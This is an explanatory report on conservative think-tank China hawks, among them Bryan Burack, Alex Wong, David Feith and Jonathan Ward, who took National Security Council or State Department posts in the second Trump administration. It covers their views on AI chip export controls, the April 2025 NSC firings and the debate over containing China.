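# Conservative think tank China hawks who took posts in the second Trump administration

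## The think tanks, the offices and who moved between them

In the months after Donald Trump began his second term as US president on 20 January 2025, a small group of analysts left conservative research institutes for jobs in his administration, most of them in offices that handle policy on China and artificial intelligence (AI). Most were China hawks, meaning that they see China's government as the main threat to the United States and favour restricting its access to American technology, capital or markets. The technology most in dispute is the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. The American firm Nvidia dominates the market for these chips. Four people clearly fit the description of a China hawk who left a conservative think tank for the administration, and five more fit it in part. Some of the administration's best-known hawks did not come from these think tanks.

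A think tank is a private organisation, usually a charity funded by donations, whose researchers write about public policy and try to persuade officials, members of Congress and journalists of their conclusions. They can propose policies, but only people in office can carry them out. The American system makes it easy to move into office, because a new president fills thousands of posts across the government and the other party's appointees lose theirs. In December 2024, the Politico newsletter NatSec Daily (2024) reported that President Biden's national security officials were looking for work in an unusually poor job market. The incoming administration needs people who know the subject and share the president's outlook, and friendly think tanks employ many of them, often officials from the party's last time in power. DePetris (2024), in *Trump is surrounded by China hawks*, recalled the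 Washington adage that "personnel is policy" when Trump had chosen his senior team but thousands of lower jobs were still open.

The Heritage Foundation prepared for a second Trump administration more openly than anyone else, publishing a 900-page policy blueprint called Project 2025. Trump kept his distance from the document during the campaign, but his administration hired people who had worked on it, including Lindsey Burke, who spent 17 years at Heritage, wrote the chapter that proposed dismantling the Department of Education, and then joined that department as a deputy chief of staff (Schultz, 2025).

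### Four institutions and their views on China

The Heritage Foundation named countering the threat from Communist China as one of its seven policy priorities in *Michael Pillsbury Joins Heritage as Senior Fellow for China Strategy*. Its fullest case on AI chips is *Trump Must Protect American AI From China* (2025), by Jeff Smith, who directs its Asian Studies Center, and Bryan Burack, then its senior adviser on China. Smith and Burack start from the premise that the United States leads by several years in the most advanced AI and that limits on chip sales protect that lead. They concede that the lead will not last, because buyers often evade the limits and China is working hard on substitutes. But they argue that a delay of a few years is still worth having if the critical breakthroughs in AI fall within those years. They also take China's spending on evasion and substitutes as proof that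 the limits work. This is the weakest step in their argument, because critics of the limits predict the same spending. A buyer who cannot rely on one supplier has every reason to build another. Smith and Burack called for a new rule to govern sales of chips and of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system), to replace a Biden-era rule that Trump had rescinded in May 2025.

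The Hudson Institute is smaller than Heritage, focuses more on foreign policy and defence, and works through its individual fellows. One of them, Nury Turkel, argued for export controls on AI in a Hudson commentary. He drew on the America First Trade Policy memorandum, in which Trump told the secretaries of state and commerce to review the whole system of controls on technology exports.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) calls itself nonpartisan, though its hard line on Iran and China puts it closest to Republicans. FDD (2025) says that the United States must be able to deter "and, if necessary, defeat" the Chinese Communist Party. It has been willing to oppose Trump on chips. Its website carries the Free Press article *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (2025), which attacks his decision that summer to let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chip to China.

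The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) takes no institutional positions. Its scholars have traditionally supported free-market economics and a strong defence, and its China specialists have generally emphasised arming Taiwan and limiting sensitive technology more than broad tariffs.

### What each office decides

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods or technology to certain foreign buyers, or require a government licence for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls, so it decides, subject to the president, which AI chips Nvidia may sell in China.

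Some of its rules cover types of product and others cover particular customers. The main instrument for customers is the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. Burack (2025), in *Commerce's 50% Rule Is a National Security Victory*, describes how the listing of Inspur, one of China's largest server companies, fell short. BIS listed the company in 2023 but not its subsidiaries, which kept acquiring American goods for Chinese government and military supercomputers until BIS listed them too in March 2025. Commerce set out to close that gap with the 50% rule, which would automatically extend the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. It released the rule on 30 September 2025, according to FDD's *Adversary Supply Chains Targeted in Major Update to U.S. Export Controls* (2025).

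The State Department takes part in these decisions but does not run them. Its officials review licence applications alongside those of Commerce, Defense and Energy, and they sit on the committee that votes on additions to the Entity List. The department's counselor is a senior adviser to the secretary of state, and its Policy Planning Staff advises the secretary on long-term strategy. Neither can approve or block a chip sale.

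The National Security Council (NSC) staff are the White House officials who prepare the president's national security decisions and coordinate the departments. The White House's *Organization of the National Security Council* defines the council's job as advising the president on how domestic, foreign and military policies fit together. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council?* (2025) describes a hierarchy of committees. Assistant secretaries from the departments work out the detail with senior NSC staff, deputy secretaries meet at the next level, cabinet members meet above them, and the president decides. NSC staff influence policy by taking part at each level and briefing the president, but they don't issue licences.

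Chris McGuire was deputy head of the NSC's technology directorate from 2022 to 2024 and coordinated all government policy on AI, semiconductors and technology competition with China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire*. That makes the directorate's top post, senior director for technology and national security, the most relevant NSC job for AI chips. David Feith held that post in early 2025.

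The top jobs at BIS, which controls chip sales abroad, require Senate confirmation, but NSC staff and the State Department's counselor and Policy Planning Staff don't need it. An analyst can therefore move from a think tank to the White House in days, while a BIS nominee may wait months.

### Who moved

The group consists of people with a record of hawkish views on China who were affiliated with a conservative think tank before taking a post at the NSC, the State Department or BIS in 2025. A dash in the table means the biographies and staff lists show no departure.

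| Name | Institution | Kind of affiliation | Post | Start | End | Meets the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Wong | Hudson | Senior fellow alongside a corporate job | NSC, principal deputy national security adviser | January 2025 | May 2025 | Yes |
| Jonathan Ward | Hudson | Senior fellow until his appointment | State, senior adviser, Policy Planning Staff | By May 2025 | – | Yes |
| Bryan Burack | Heritage | Full-time | NSC, director for China and Mongolia | 2025 | 2025 | Yes |
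| Andrew Harding | Heritage | Full-time | NSC, special assistant for Asia | 2025 | 2025 | Yes |
| Michael Needham | Heritage; American Compass | Long past; chairman | State, counselor | By May 2025 | – | In part |
| Alexei Bulazel | Foundation for American Innovation | Nonresident fellow | NSC, senior director for cyber | By May 2025 | – | In part |
| Ivan Kanapathy | Two centrist defence and foreign policy institutes | Senior associate; nonresident fellow | NSC, senior director for Asia | By May 2025 | – | In part |
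| David Feith | Center for a New American Security | Adjunct fellow, start date unclear | NSC, senior director for technology and national security | Early 2025 | April 2025 | In part |
| Kara Frederick | Heritage | Full-time | White House, senior policy adviser to the deputy chief of staff | January 2025 | – | In part |

Burack is the closest match to the type and the least known. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Bryan Burack*, he spent eight years on the staff of Congress, moved to Heritage in 2023, served on the NSC in 2025 and has since left Heritage. He published his position on AI early. Burack and Rohlman (2025) argued in *President Trump Is Protecting America's Technological Edge Over China* that the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was a reason for tighter chip controls, since its models had relied on large numbers of Nvidia chips. Heritage doesn't give the months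 of his government service. He published articles in March, April and June 2025 and then again from late October, so he most likely served in the summer, though a short spell at the very start of the year would also fit.

Harding followed the same path at a more junior level and then returned to Heritage, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Andrew Harding*. His work covered China's reach in the Pacific Islands and East Asia, and little of it dealt with AI.

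The table's two Hudson cases differ in that Hudson was not Wong's main employer. The Wire China's 2025 list of Trump officials likely to deal with China gives Ward's Hudson fellowship as his most recent position. Wong was head of public affairs at Coupang, a large Asian e-commerce company, while he was a senior fellow at Hudson, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Alex Wong*. He had also been a State Department official in Trump's first term and chairman of a congressional commission on China. Trump named him deputy national security advisor in November 2024, and he was at work by January 2025, according to Jewish Insider's *Deputy National Security Advisor Alex Wong wins accolades across the GOP divide* (2025). He was reported to be among the officials leaving in the National Security Council staff cuts of 23 May, according to the Institute for Global Affairs' *After Mike Waltz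 Exit, Trump Slashes NSC Staff* (2025).

Feith is the person readers are most likely to misclassify, because he is now a senior fellow at Hudson, where he writes about AI and export controls. He took up that fellowship after his NSC post. Jewish Insider's *Top NSC staffers forced out after Trump meeting with Laura Loomer* (2025) reported that the White House dismissed him from that post in April 2025. The Hudson Institute's *David Feith* also lists an undated adjunct fellowship at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Even if that fellowship came before his NSC post, it would not count as a conservative affiliation, because CNAS is a bipartisan institution that has supplied many officials to Democratic administrations. Before joining the NSC, Feith worked for The Wall Street Journal's editorial pages and in the State Department during Trump's first term.

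Kanapathy falls short for a similar reason. He has a hawkish record on Taiwan, but his think tank ties were to the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, neither of which is conservative, and from 2021 he worked at a consulting firm. Bulazel was a fellow at a right-leaning think tank, but only a nonresident one, and his field is computer security more than China. Both men still held their posts in July 2025, when the Institute for Global Affairs last updated its tracker. Needham spent more than a decade at Heritage, later served as Marco Rubio's chief of staff, and most recently chaired American Compass, a think tank that makes the conservative case for industrial policy. He owes his post at least as much to Rubio, now secretary of state, as to either institution.

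Kara Frederick fully meets the first condition. ProPublica's *Kara Frederick*, drawn from her financial disclosure, shows that she directed Heritage's Tech Policy Center from May 2021 until January 2025. But her public record on China is mostly about TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and she worked in the office of the White House deputy chief of staff, which is not one of the three offices.

FDD supplied people to the administration, but not for work on China. Michael Waltz, Trump's national security adviser until May 2025, was a China hawk and former FDD fellow, but he came to the White House from Congress, where he had served for six years. The NSC hired Merav Ceren, whose biography appears on FDD's website, as its director for Israel and Iran, according to JNS's *'A patriotic American,' White House says of adviser accused of dual loyalty*. Nick Stewart, another appointee with FDD ties,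 also worked on Iran. Jewish Insider reported that Richard Goldberg spent some months as senior counselor to the White House's energy council before returning to FDD.

No AEI analyst appears on either The Wire China's list or the Institute for Global Affairs' tracker. The one relevant person, Ryan Fedasiuk, advised the State Department on relations with China before he became an AEI fellow for China and technology, according to The Free Press' *Ryan Fedasiuk*. The lack of AEI names on the lists is only moderate evidence that no AEI analyst joined the administration. Both lists concentrate on senior officials, and both omit Burack and Harding, even though Heritage's staff biographies record their NSC service. The lists could also have omitted a junior appointee from AEI.

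The Wire China names two political appointees at BIS: Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer, and Landon Heid, a nominee from the staff of the House Select Committee on China. Neither came from a think tank, but the list does not cover the bureau's lower political posts, and some of those appointees may have.

Three other officials are often grouped with the conservative think tank China hawks but don't fit the description. Jacob Helberg, Trump's choice for the State Department's top economic post, is a hawk who campaigned for a ban on TikTok, but he came from the data company Palantir. Elbridge Colby, who has called China "by far the biggest threat to the U.S.", went to the Pentagon, but CNAS, where he used to work, is not a conservative institution. Dean Ball had briefly been a nonresident fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, but he had no reputation as a China hawk, and Dille, writing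 for MeriTalk, describes his four months in the White House science office as work on the administration's general AI plan.

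## The National Security Council: David Feith, Alex Wong and their colleagues

David Feith held the NSC post most closely related to AI chips for less than three months. He had argued for years beforehand that the United States should limit China's access to American technology and money. Since losing the job, he has publicly criticised the administration's chip policy. Alex Wong outranked him and stayed about a month longer, but said far less about technology.

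### Feith's record before 2025

Feith came to China policy from journalism. According to the Hudson Institute, he edited opinion articles for The Wall Street Journal in New York from 2010 and wrote editorials on Asia from Hong Kong between 2013 and 2017. He then joined the State Department, first on its Policy Planning Staff and later as deputy assistant secretary for East Asian and Pacific affairs. After leaving in 2021, he became an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. Jewish Insider's *Trump's National Security Council staffs up* (2025) still listed that affiliation in January, so the fellowship preceded his NSC post.

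Feith had mentioned AI in print by November 2021. In *The Most Powerful Data Broker in the World Is Winning the War* (The New York Times, 2021), he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called data the oil of the 21st century and the resource that would fuel AI algorithms. They argued that Xi Jinping, China's leader, was winning the contest for data by walling off China's while collecting everyone else's. AI was a supporting point in an article about data, and their opening argument did not mention chips.

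Feith (2023) set out his wider position in *Standing United Against the People's Republic of China's Economic Aggression*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 18 May 2023. He argued that Xi wants China to depend less on foreign technology while other countries depend more on China, so that Beijing can threaten to cut them off. He proposed a policy he called "constrainment", which would accept that the two economies will stay connected but strictly limit China's access to technology, capital and data to keep the balance of dependence in America's favour. He welcomed the Biden administration's new controls on advanced chips because, if officials enforced them diligently, China would still need American and allied suppliers. At that point he based his case for chip controls on economic leverage, not AI. He also warned against letting China dominate older,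 simpler chips, which go into cars and critical infrastructure.

The weak point in this testimony was the evidence that Chinese pressure works. The Center for Strategic and International Studies had examined eight cases since 2010 and found that Beijing clearly got its way in only two, against Mongolia and the Philippines. Feith replied that the count missed the larger effect, which is that governments and companies stay quiet for fear of losing Chinese business. His main example was China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which several countries had called genocide but almost none had punished. According to the hearing transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Representative Andy Kim objected that the world had also struggled to stop the killing in Darfur, and that market power was not always the reason. Kim was right that inaction over Xinjiang proves little about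 economic coercion. But Feith's policy depended only on the risk that China could make more effective threats if it gained more control over vital supplies. In 2025, China's limits on rare earth exports helped push Washington into a trade truce.

In response to Michael Waltz, then a congressman, Feith said that the board that runs the military's retirement savings plan had a duty to take its money out of China. He also agreed with Waltz that the Chinese Communist Party was in a cold war with the United States. When another member asked how to stop Beijing from influencing what Americans see, Feith proposed finding "an appropriate way to ban TikTok", saying that no adversary had ever had such influence inside American democracy.

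In April 2024, Feith appeared at the Hudson Institute, which later employed him. The event, *Chips and the China Threat*, centered on a book by Jonathan Ward, who later went to the State Department. Hudson invited Feith to discuss chip rules, which Hudson described as strong but with gaps in enforcement.

### The technology post and the America First Investment Policy

Feith joined the NSC in January 2025 as special assistant to the president and senior director for technology and national security. His boss was Waltz, the national security adviser, who had questioned him in 2023 as a congressman. The job covered AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and the supply chain for quantum computing.

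The only policy from those months that Feith has discussed at any length is the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum that Trump signed in February 2025. In *Trump 1.0 vs Trump 2.0 and China*, an interview with the journalist Bob Davis for The Wire China, Feith (2026) said the policy called for tighter rules on Chinese investment in the United States, including purchases of farmland and technology companies and the building of new plants. It also called for stronger limits on investment in China by American investors, such as venture capital and private equity firms. The Biden administration had begun to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and quantum computing, and the new policy proposed to add biotechnology and other fields.

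A memorandum of this kind sets out what departments should work on, and they must then write the rules. Feith said in January 2026 that little of this had happened. His verdict deserves some weight because he had helped produce the policy and had no obvious reason to play down its effect.

Feith gave two reasons. The first was that investment limits are not among the China issues that move Trump, who cares most about trade, tariffs, fentanyl and his own diplomacy with Xi. The second was that the administration had become cautious after the trade war, in which China used its hold over rare earths. As an example of the first, Feith described a televised cabinet meeting in the summer of 2025. Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, was presenting a plan to restrict Chinese purchases of American farmland, which should have been an easy cause for a Republican administration. Feith said Trump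 more or less cut her off and seemed uncomfortable with the idea.

### The dismissals of April 2025

By the end of March 2025 Waltz's staff were in trouble. Waltz had accidentally added the editor of The Atlantic to a Signal group chat in which officials were planning air strikes in Yemen. A source told CBS News (*Trump National Security Council staffers purged, U.S. officials say*) that this mistake "opened the door" to a review of NSC staff, including whether they were loyal enough to the president and whom they had been meeting.

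Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who has promoted conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001, had a separate complaint about how Waltz chose his staff. Lee, Madhani and Miller (2025) reported in *Trump fires NSC officials day after far-right activist Laura Loomer raises concerns* that she resented being excluded from the vetting and thought he had hired too many "neocons", or neoconservatives, the Republicans who favour a forceful foreign policy and were most influential under George W. Bush.

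On Wednesday 2 April she took her complaint to Trump in the Oval Office and urged him to remove staff she considered disloyal. Vice President JD Vance, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Waltz himself and Sergio Gor, the head of the Presidential Personnel Office, also attended. Gor's office then began firing people. Lee and colleagues named three senior officials among those fired: Feith; Brian Walsh, who worked on intelligence; and Thomas Boodry, who handled relations with Congress. CBS News counted at least six firings, and a source told Axios' *Scoop* that there might be as many as ten.

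Trump confirmed the firings to reporters on Air Force One on Thursday 3 April. He said he would always let go of people he didn't like, people who couldn't do the job and people who might be loyal to someone else. He denied that Loomer had anything to do with the firings. He also called her a patriot, and said that she had recommended people for jobs and that he sometimes listened to her recommendations. Loomer appeared to take credit in a post on X that evening, referring to the officials she had "reported" to the president.

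Trump's denial is hard to accept in full because the firings began within a day of the meeting. But Loomer may not have been the only cause. The source who spoke to CBS News said that discussions about these officials had started before she arrived and that her material then ensured they were fired. That account fits both the speed of the firings and the trouble Waltz was already in.

None of this explains why Feith was on the list. In the January 2026 interview, Davis put two theories to him. One was that Loomer objected to his father, Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official under George W. Bush and a well-known neoconservative. The other was that Feith's job put him in a position to restrict chip sales to the Middle East, which could have upset a cryptocurrency deal involving the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. Feith said of the cryptocurrency theory, "We don't know, but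 that's not my belief". He did not address the theory about his father, and said only that presidents should have the team they want and that this one takes advice from many places.

The family theory has more evidence behind it. A source told Axios at the time that people were calling the firings "an anti-neocon move", and Loomer had been complaining about neoconservatives for weeks. Walsh and Boodry lost their jobs in the same round although neither worked on chips, so the cryptocurrency theory would not explain their firings. Feith might have had more than one enemy. But there is little sign that Trump fired him for wanting tighter limits on China, so his dismissal is poor evidence of a purge of China hawks as such.

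### Feith's views since leaving office

Feith then joined Hudson as a senior fellow. In October 2025 he wrote in The Washington Post that the administration had taken a soft line on TikTok, chip controls and Taiwan. That month he and Chris McGuire, the former NSC technology official, warned in The Free Press that Chinese investment in car making was a security risk.

His sharpest criticism concerns chip sales to China. When Davis asked him in January 2026 about Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 there, Feith called it "a big mistake" that would contribute greatly to China's progress in commercial and military AI. He argued that China already has plenty of engineers and electric power, so the United States should not give away the computing hardware in which it leads. He credited the administration with putting conditions on the sales, and said it would take time to see how many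 chips got through.

Davis also raised the common complaint that export controls are full of loopholes. Feith accepted that they were too narrow and that officials had enforced them too weakly, but said that they were "still very effective". He thought the best control was the simplest, the ban on selling China extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines print the finest circuits on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Since Trump's first term, the United States has pressed ASML and the Dutch government not to sell any to China. Feith thought the worst controls were rules that barred sales of tools to one Chinese factory but allowed them to another across the street. His distinction usefully shifts the argument from whether controls work to which ones do. However, a ban on a product with one maker is easy to police, while chips are small, numerous and sold through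 many middlemen, so the success of the lithography ban does not show that limits on chip sales will work as well.

Feith returned to that problem on 11 June 2026, in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) said that computing power was likely to decide the AI contest, though in 2021 he had given data that role. He cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. He also cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

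The two estimates can both be right. If 660,000 chips are a third of the total, China had the equivalent of about two million H100s. The Institute for Progress expected American production in 2026 alone to equal almost seven million of Nvidia's B300, a much more powerful chip. So even if many chips got past the controls, China could still have been far behind. It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused, since China trailed in chip making before they began.

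Critics reply that controls push China to build its own industry. Feith answered that China would pursue self-reliance in chips anyway, because it also came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail, where the United States never imposed comparable controls. That is a better argument than pointing to Chinese spending on substitutes as proof of success, as Smith and Burack did at Heritage. It shows that Beijing did not need export controls as a motive, though the controls may still have made Chinese companies, which had been content to buy from Nvidia, more willing to buy from Huawei.

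Much of the June testimony was about gaps in the rules. Chinese companies can rent American chips over the internet from data centres in other countries, and they can buy chip-making tools from Japanese and Dutch suppliers that American rules do not fully bind. Feith asked the Senate to pass a package of bills to close these gaps. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write limits on chip sales into law and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving sensitive licences. Feith had seen how quickly a president can reverse his own export rules, and had clear reason to prefer a statute, which a president cannot repeal.

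Feith attributes the softer policy to how Trump runs his staff. In the first term, Feith said in the January interview, officials across the government felt free to propose tough measures on China. Trump often held these back while he negotiated over trade, but the proposals piled up. When the pandemic turned him against Beijing in March 2020, his officials had more than three years of plans ready. In the second term, by Feith's account, Trump does not encourage such proposals, and his team pursues only what he asks for.

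Feith saw the first term from inside, but the White House removed him early in the second, so he has seen most of it as an outsider. The contrast between the terms is also partly one of timing. By Feith's account, Trump spent the first three years of his first term seeking a trade deal and approved the most aggressive financial measures only after the pandemic began. A hawk in early 2019 might have been just as disappointed. But if Feith is right, a president who turned against Beijing late in this term would have fewer plans ready than in the first.

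Feith's position on TikTok has changed little since 2023. Under the sale that Trump approved, which closed on 22 January 2026, the app's Chinese owner ByteDance keeps 19.9% of the American business and still owns the algorithm that chooses what users see. Feith said he feared that Trump had too much faith in these terms. He was more positive on Taiwan, praising a trade deal and new arms sales, and he backed Trump's plan for a much larger defence budget.

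Later in 2026, Feith and Goodrich (2026) argued in *China Presses a Weakness in America's Tech Policy* that American strategy must cover the language chips use as well as the machines that make them. Feith remains a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute and advises Capstone, a policy research firm. Hudson says he has also consulted for a wide range of financial and corporate clients.

### Alex Wong and the departures of May 2025

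Wong, the Hudson senior fellow who became Waltz's principal deputy, was an Asia specialist. He had worked on North Korea policy in Trump's first term and earlier for Senator Tom Cotton, according to the Institute for Global Affairs. He has argued that the Chinese Communist Party bases its legitimacy on diminishing American interests. If so, better terms of trade cannot end the rivalry, because the party needs it to justify its rule at home. The usual counter-argument is that the party's standing depends more on prosperity and order, which give it good reasons to avoid a confrontation. The disagreement matters because Trump's policy relies heavily on personal dealings with Xi. On Wong's view, such dealings can win a pause but not much more. Feith has similarly doubted that any president's charm can overcome Xi's ideology and interests. Wong's biographies mention no work on AI.

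In late March 2025 Loomer also used X to question the loyalty of Wong and his wife, who worked at the Justice Department. Wong survived the April firings but lost his post after Trump removed Waltz at the start of May. Trump chose Waltz as ambassador to the United Nations and made Rubio, the secretary of state, acting national security adviser as well. Wong's exact last day is unclear. *Deputy National Security Advisor*, a list copied from Wikipedia, gives 1 May as the end of his term and 23 May, the day of the NSC staff cuts, as the start of his successor's. Wong may therefore have lost his authority in early May but kept his job until late in the month.

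Some observers expected the change to soften policy. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, told Nikkei Asia in *Trump fires national security adviser, signaling new China line* (2025) that two of Trump's more hawkish advisers, evidently Waltz and Wong, had gone. She said this opened the way for people closer to Trump in their reluctance to confront China militarily, especially over Taiwan.

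The replacements only partly fit that prediction. Robert Gabriel, who took Wong's post, was a former speechwriter and campaign adviser close to Wiles. Andrew Baker, the other new deputy, was a former diplomat who advised Vance. Neither had made his name on China. But Rubio, now in charge of both, was a hawk who had spent years in the Senate warning about Beijing, and as late as September 2024 he wrote that it was close to destroying American economic supremacy. He also had another department to run, and the council no longer had its senior Asia specialist. Gabriel left in May 2026. According to the list, his successor was Michael Needham, who began the term as the State Department's counselor.

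### Kanapathy, Bulazel and Harding

Ivan Kanapathy, the senior director for Asia, is a former Marine officer who served on the NSC in Trump's first term. He focuses mainly on the defence of Taiwan and has no comparable record on AI. Unlike Feith and Wong, he kept his post through the April firings and the May cuts, which is another reason to doubt that the White House was removing people simply for being hawkish on China.

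Alexei Bulazel, the senior director for cyber, also returned from the first term, when he worked on cyber policy for military and intelligence operations. Seldon's *Alexei Bulazel Rejoins National Security Council in Senior Cyber Role* lists AI among his subjects at the Foundation for American Innovation but does not give his position on it. He spent most of his career in technical security work, at Apple and then Oracle. The NSC publishes no organisation chart, so it is uncertain whether he or Kanapathy was still in post in December 2026.

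Andrew Harding briefly worked at the NSC, where he supported its Asia directorate. He is now a senior manager at the Heritage Foundation and coordinates its work on China. His Heritage biography lists no work on AI.

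## The State Department: Jonathan Ward and Michael Needham

Jonathan Ward joined the State Department after writing a book on how the United States could defeat China economically. Michael Needham had less expertise in China strategy, but he had worked for Marco Rubio for years and has risen much higher than Ward. Both started under Rubio alongside Michael Anton, who had argued against going to war with China over Taiwan. Anton was the department's first head of long-term strategy in Trump's second term.

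### Ward's plan to contain China

Ward trained as a historian. According to Hudson Institute's *Jonathan Ward*, he wrote his Oxford doctorate on relations between China and India, using Chinese archives that the Communist Party has since closed. He then ran Atlas Organization, a consulting firm that advised large American companies on China, and he also advised the Defense Department. At Hudson he worked mainly on the economic side of the U.S.-China rivalry.

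Ward's first book, *China's Vision of Victory*, used the Chinese Communist Party's own documents to argue that it wants China to be the dominant world power by 2049. He wrote *The Decisive Decade* (2023) for readers who asked what to do about it. In *Containing China While Rebuilding the United States, With Jonathan Ward* (2023), a podcast from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, he called the 2049 date mostly symbolic and said the United States would win or lose the contest by 2030. Several of the party's industrial and military plans come to fruition in the 2020s. He argued that if Chinese companies entrench themselves in world markets during those years, nobody will get a second chance to dislodge them. He dismissed the theory that China has already peaked, because he expected its ageing population to hold it back only after 2030.

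Ward's deadline seems weaker than the rest of his argument. In a review of *The Decisive Decade* published by Air University Press, First Lieutenant Alexandra Vreeman cites the book's projection that China's economy would be twice the size of America's by 2030. In 2025, it was about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates. But Ward's argument doesn't depend on the projection, since China came to dominate batteries and solar panels without overtaking the American economy.

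Ward divides the contest into four arenas: economic, diplomatic, military and ideological. Nearly half the book is about the first, where he wants to rebuild American and allied industry while practising what he calls economic containment. His premise is that China cannot reach its goals without technology, money and customers from the United States and its allies, which by his figures produce over half the world's output and hold about three-quarters of its wealth. If they withhold all three, he argues, China's growth will slow, and its debts and shrinking workforce will begin to hurt.

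The restrictions follow from that claim:

- **Technology:** Ward would stop transfers to China, including legal ones, and set the intelligence agencies and police to finding the illegal ones.
- **Capital:** he would end American investment that helps Chinese companies grow and deny China access to the global financial system.
- **Markets:** he would shut Chinese companies out of most of the developed world.
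- **American companies in China:** he would curtail their business there. Apple and Caterpillar are two of his examples of firms that depend on China too heavily.

Ward's main targets are Chinese companies with state backing, above all the 97 large groups that the central government owns. He told the ITIF podcast that he wanted "strategic decoupling" limited to the right industries and technologies, not a complete break. In the same conversation, he said he hoped to deny China the vast majority of the world's developed markets, which is hard to reconcile with a limited decoupling.

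In diplomacy, according to a podcast summary on Audioboom, Ward wants the United States to strengthen groupings such as the Quad, which joins it with Japan, India and Australia, and to compete for poorer countries with real investment instead of lectures. His military plan relies on defences along the islands off China's coast that are strong enough to convince Beijing an attack would fail. In the arena of ideas, he wants democracies to give up the belief that trade will liberalise China, citing the abuse of the Uyghurs and the party's use of technology for social control. He thought Washington had largely given up that belief by 2023 but Wall Street had not.

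Vreeman found the economic chapters the most convincing but complained that the individual proposals were not new. The Commerce Department, the Treasury's sanctions office and the committee that screens foreign investment had pursued similar measures for most of a decade, and Ward said little about how well those measures had worked. This is a serious omission, because they are the best available evidence on whether containment slows China.

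Ward's published record contains little about AI. Only the host mentioned it in the ITIF conversation, and Vreeman's review discusses semiconductors but not AI. According to the Audioboom summary, Ward urges democracies to lead the "fourth industrial revolution", a loose term that usually covers AI, robotics and biotechnology. He would deny China any technology that contributes to its rise, which would plainly include AI chips. But that principle doesn't settle how powerful a chip must be before its sale needs a licence, or what to do about Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad.

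### Would containment work?

The usual alternative is for the United States to concentrate on its own progress. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president and one of the podcast's hosts, put this view to Ward and attributed it to the economist Larry Summers. Ward replied that there is no point in speeding up your car if your adversary is in the passenger seat. He said Chinese companies copy or steal what American ones invent, and state money then lets them sell it around the world. He added that trade with the West had paid for a first-rate Chinese military.

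This answer is good where copying is easy but weaker where the know-how is hard to transfer, as in the most advanced chip making. It also leaves out the research that American companies fund from their sales in China.

Atkinson accepted most of Ward's case but pressed him on ordinary goods. He was happy for Caterpillar to sell bulldozers in China, because China would otherwise build the same roads with Chinese bulldozers. Ward answered that American companies had gone into China for its huge market and ended up handing over their technology. He recalled a Chinese telecommunications executive who told him the country was a giant incubator for foreign inventions.

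But Ward was describing companies that set up in China, while Atkinson was talking about exports. Atkinson has the stronger argument on bulldozers. Advanced AI chips are different because Chinese manufacturers cannot yet match them in quality or quantity, so refusing to sell them leaves the buyer with something worse. Ward's strategy is therefore much more persuasive for a few technologies than for trade in general.

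*Gutting the Gimmickry in U.S.-China Relations*, a largely admiring review of the book in The National Interest, describes an older precedent. Before the First World War, President William Howard Taft pressed American banks to invest in China to check Russian and Japanese influence there, but J. P. Morgan eventually pulled out. Sceptics conclude that governments cannot make financiers serve a national strategy. The precedent is a stronger argument against Ward's hope of enlisting American companies in what the Audioboom summary calls a "corporate battle fleet" than against his restrictions, since forbidding a deal is easier than making a bank lend.

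Ward's plan also depends on allies. "It can't be America alone," he said. If Japan or Germany keeps selling China what the United States withholds, American companies lose the business with little harm to China. Yet in 2025 Trump put tariffs on nearly every American ally. Canada and Mexico were among his first targets, though Ward had called for closer economic integration in North America.

### Needham, Heritage and American Compass

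Needham built his career in political organising, not research. He was chief executive of Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's political arm, before going to work for Rubio in 2018, according to the Latin Times. He became Rubio's chief of staff in the Senate. Caputo (2026), in *Dan Holler, Rubio's "indispensable" adviser, leaving State Dept*, places him in the small group of advisers who helped develop Rubio's "Common Good Capitalism", the idea that companies have obligations to their workers and country as well as their shareholders.

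In his best-known remarks on China, quoted by The Wire China, he accused the country of "using slave labor to make products" and called TikTok "China's addictive propaganda and espionage app". Rubio had also taken up the issue of forced labour, as a leading sponsor of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021. That law requires customs officials to presume that anything from Xinjiang involved forced labour unless the importer can show otherwise.

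Needham's move from Heritage to the chairmanship of American Compass crossed one of the main divides in conservative economics. Heritage traditionally held that trade makes both sides richer and that governments are bad at picking which industries to support. Its analysts backed permanent normal trade relations with China in 2000. On this view, restricting trade with China is an exception that needs a specific reason, usually that the product would help China's military.

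American Compass, which the former Mitt Romney adviser Oren Cass founded in 2020, starts from the opposite presumption. It argues that trade with China was never a free market, because Beijing subsidises its manufacturers and holds down wages and consumption. In its view, American companies responded sensibly to those conditions by moving production there, but the United States lost factories and skills it needed. American Compass therefore favours tariffs, an end to China's normal trade status and limits on investment in both directions. Its argument covers furniture and steel as well as chips, because it sees harm in losing production of any kind.

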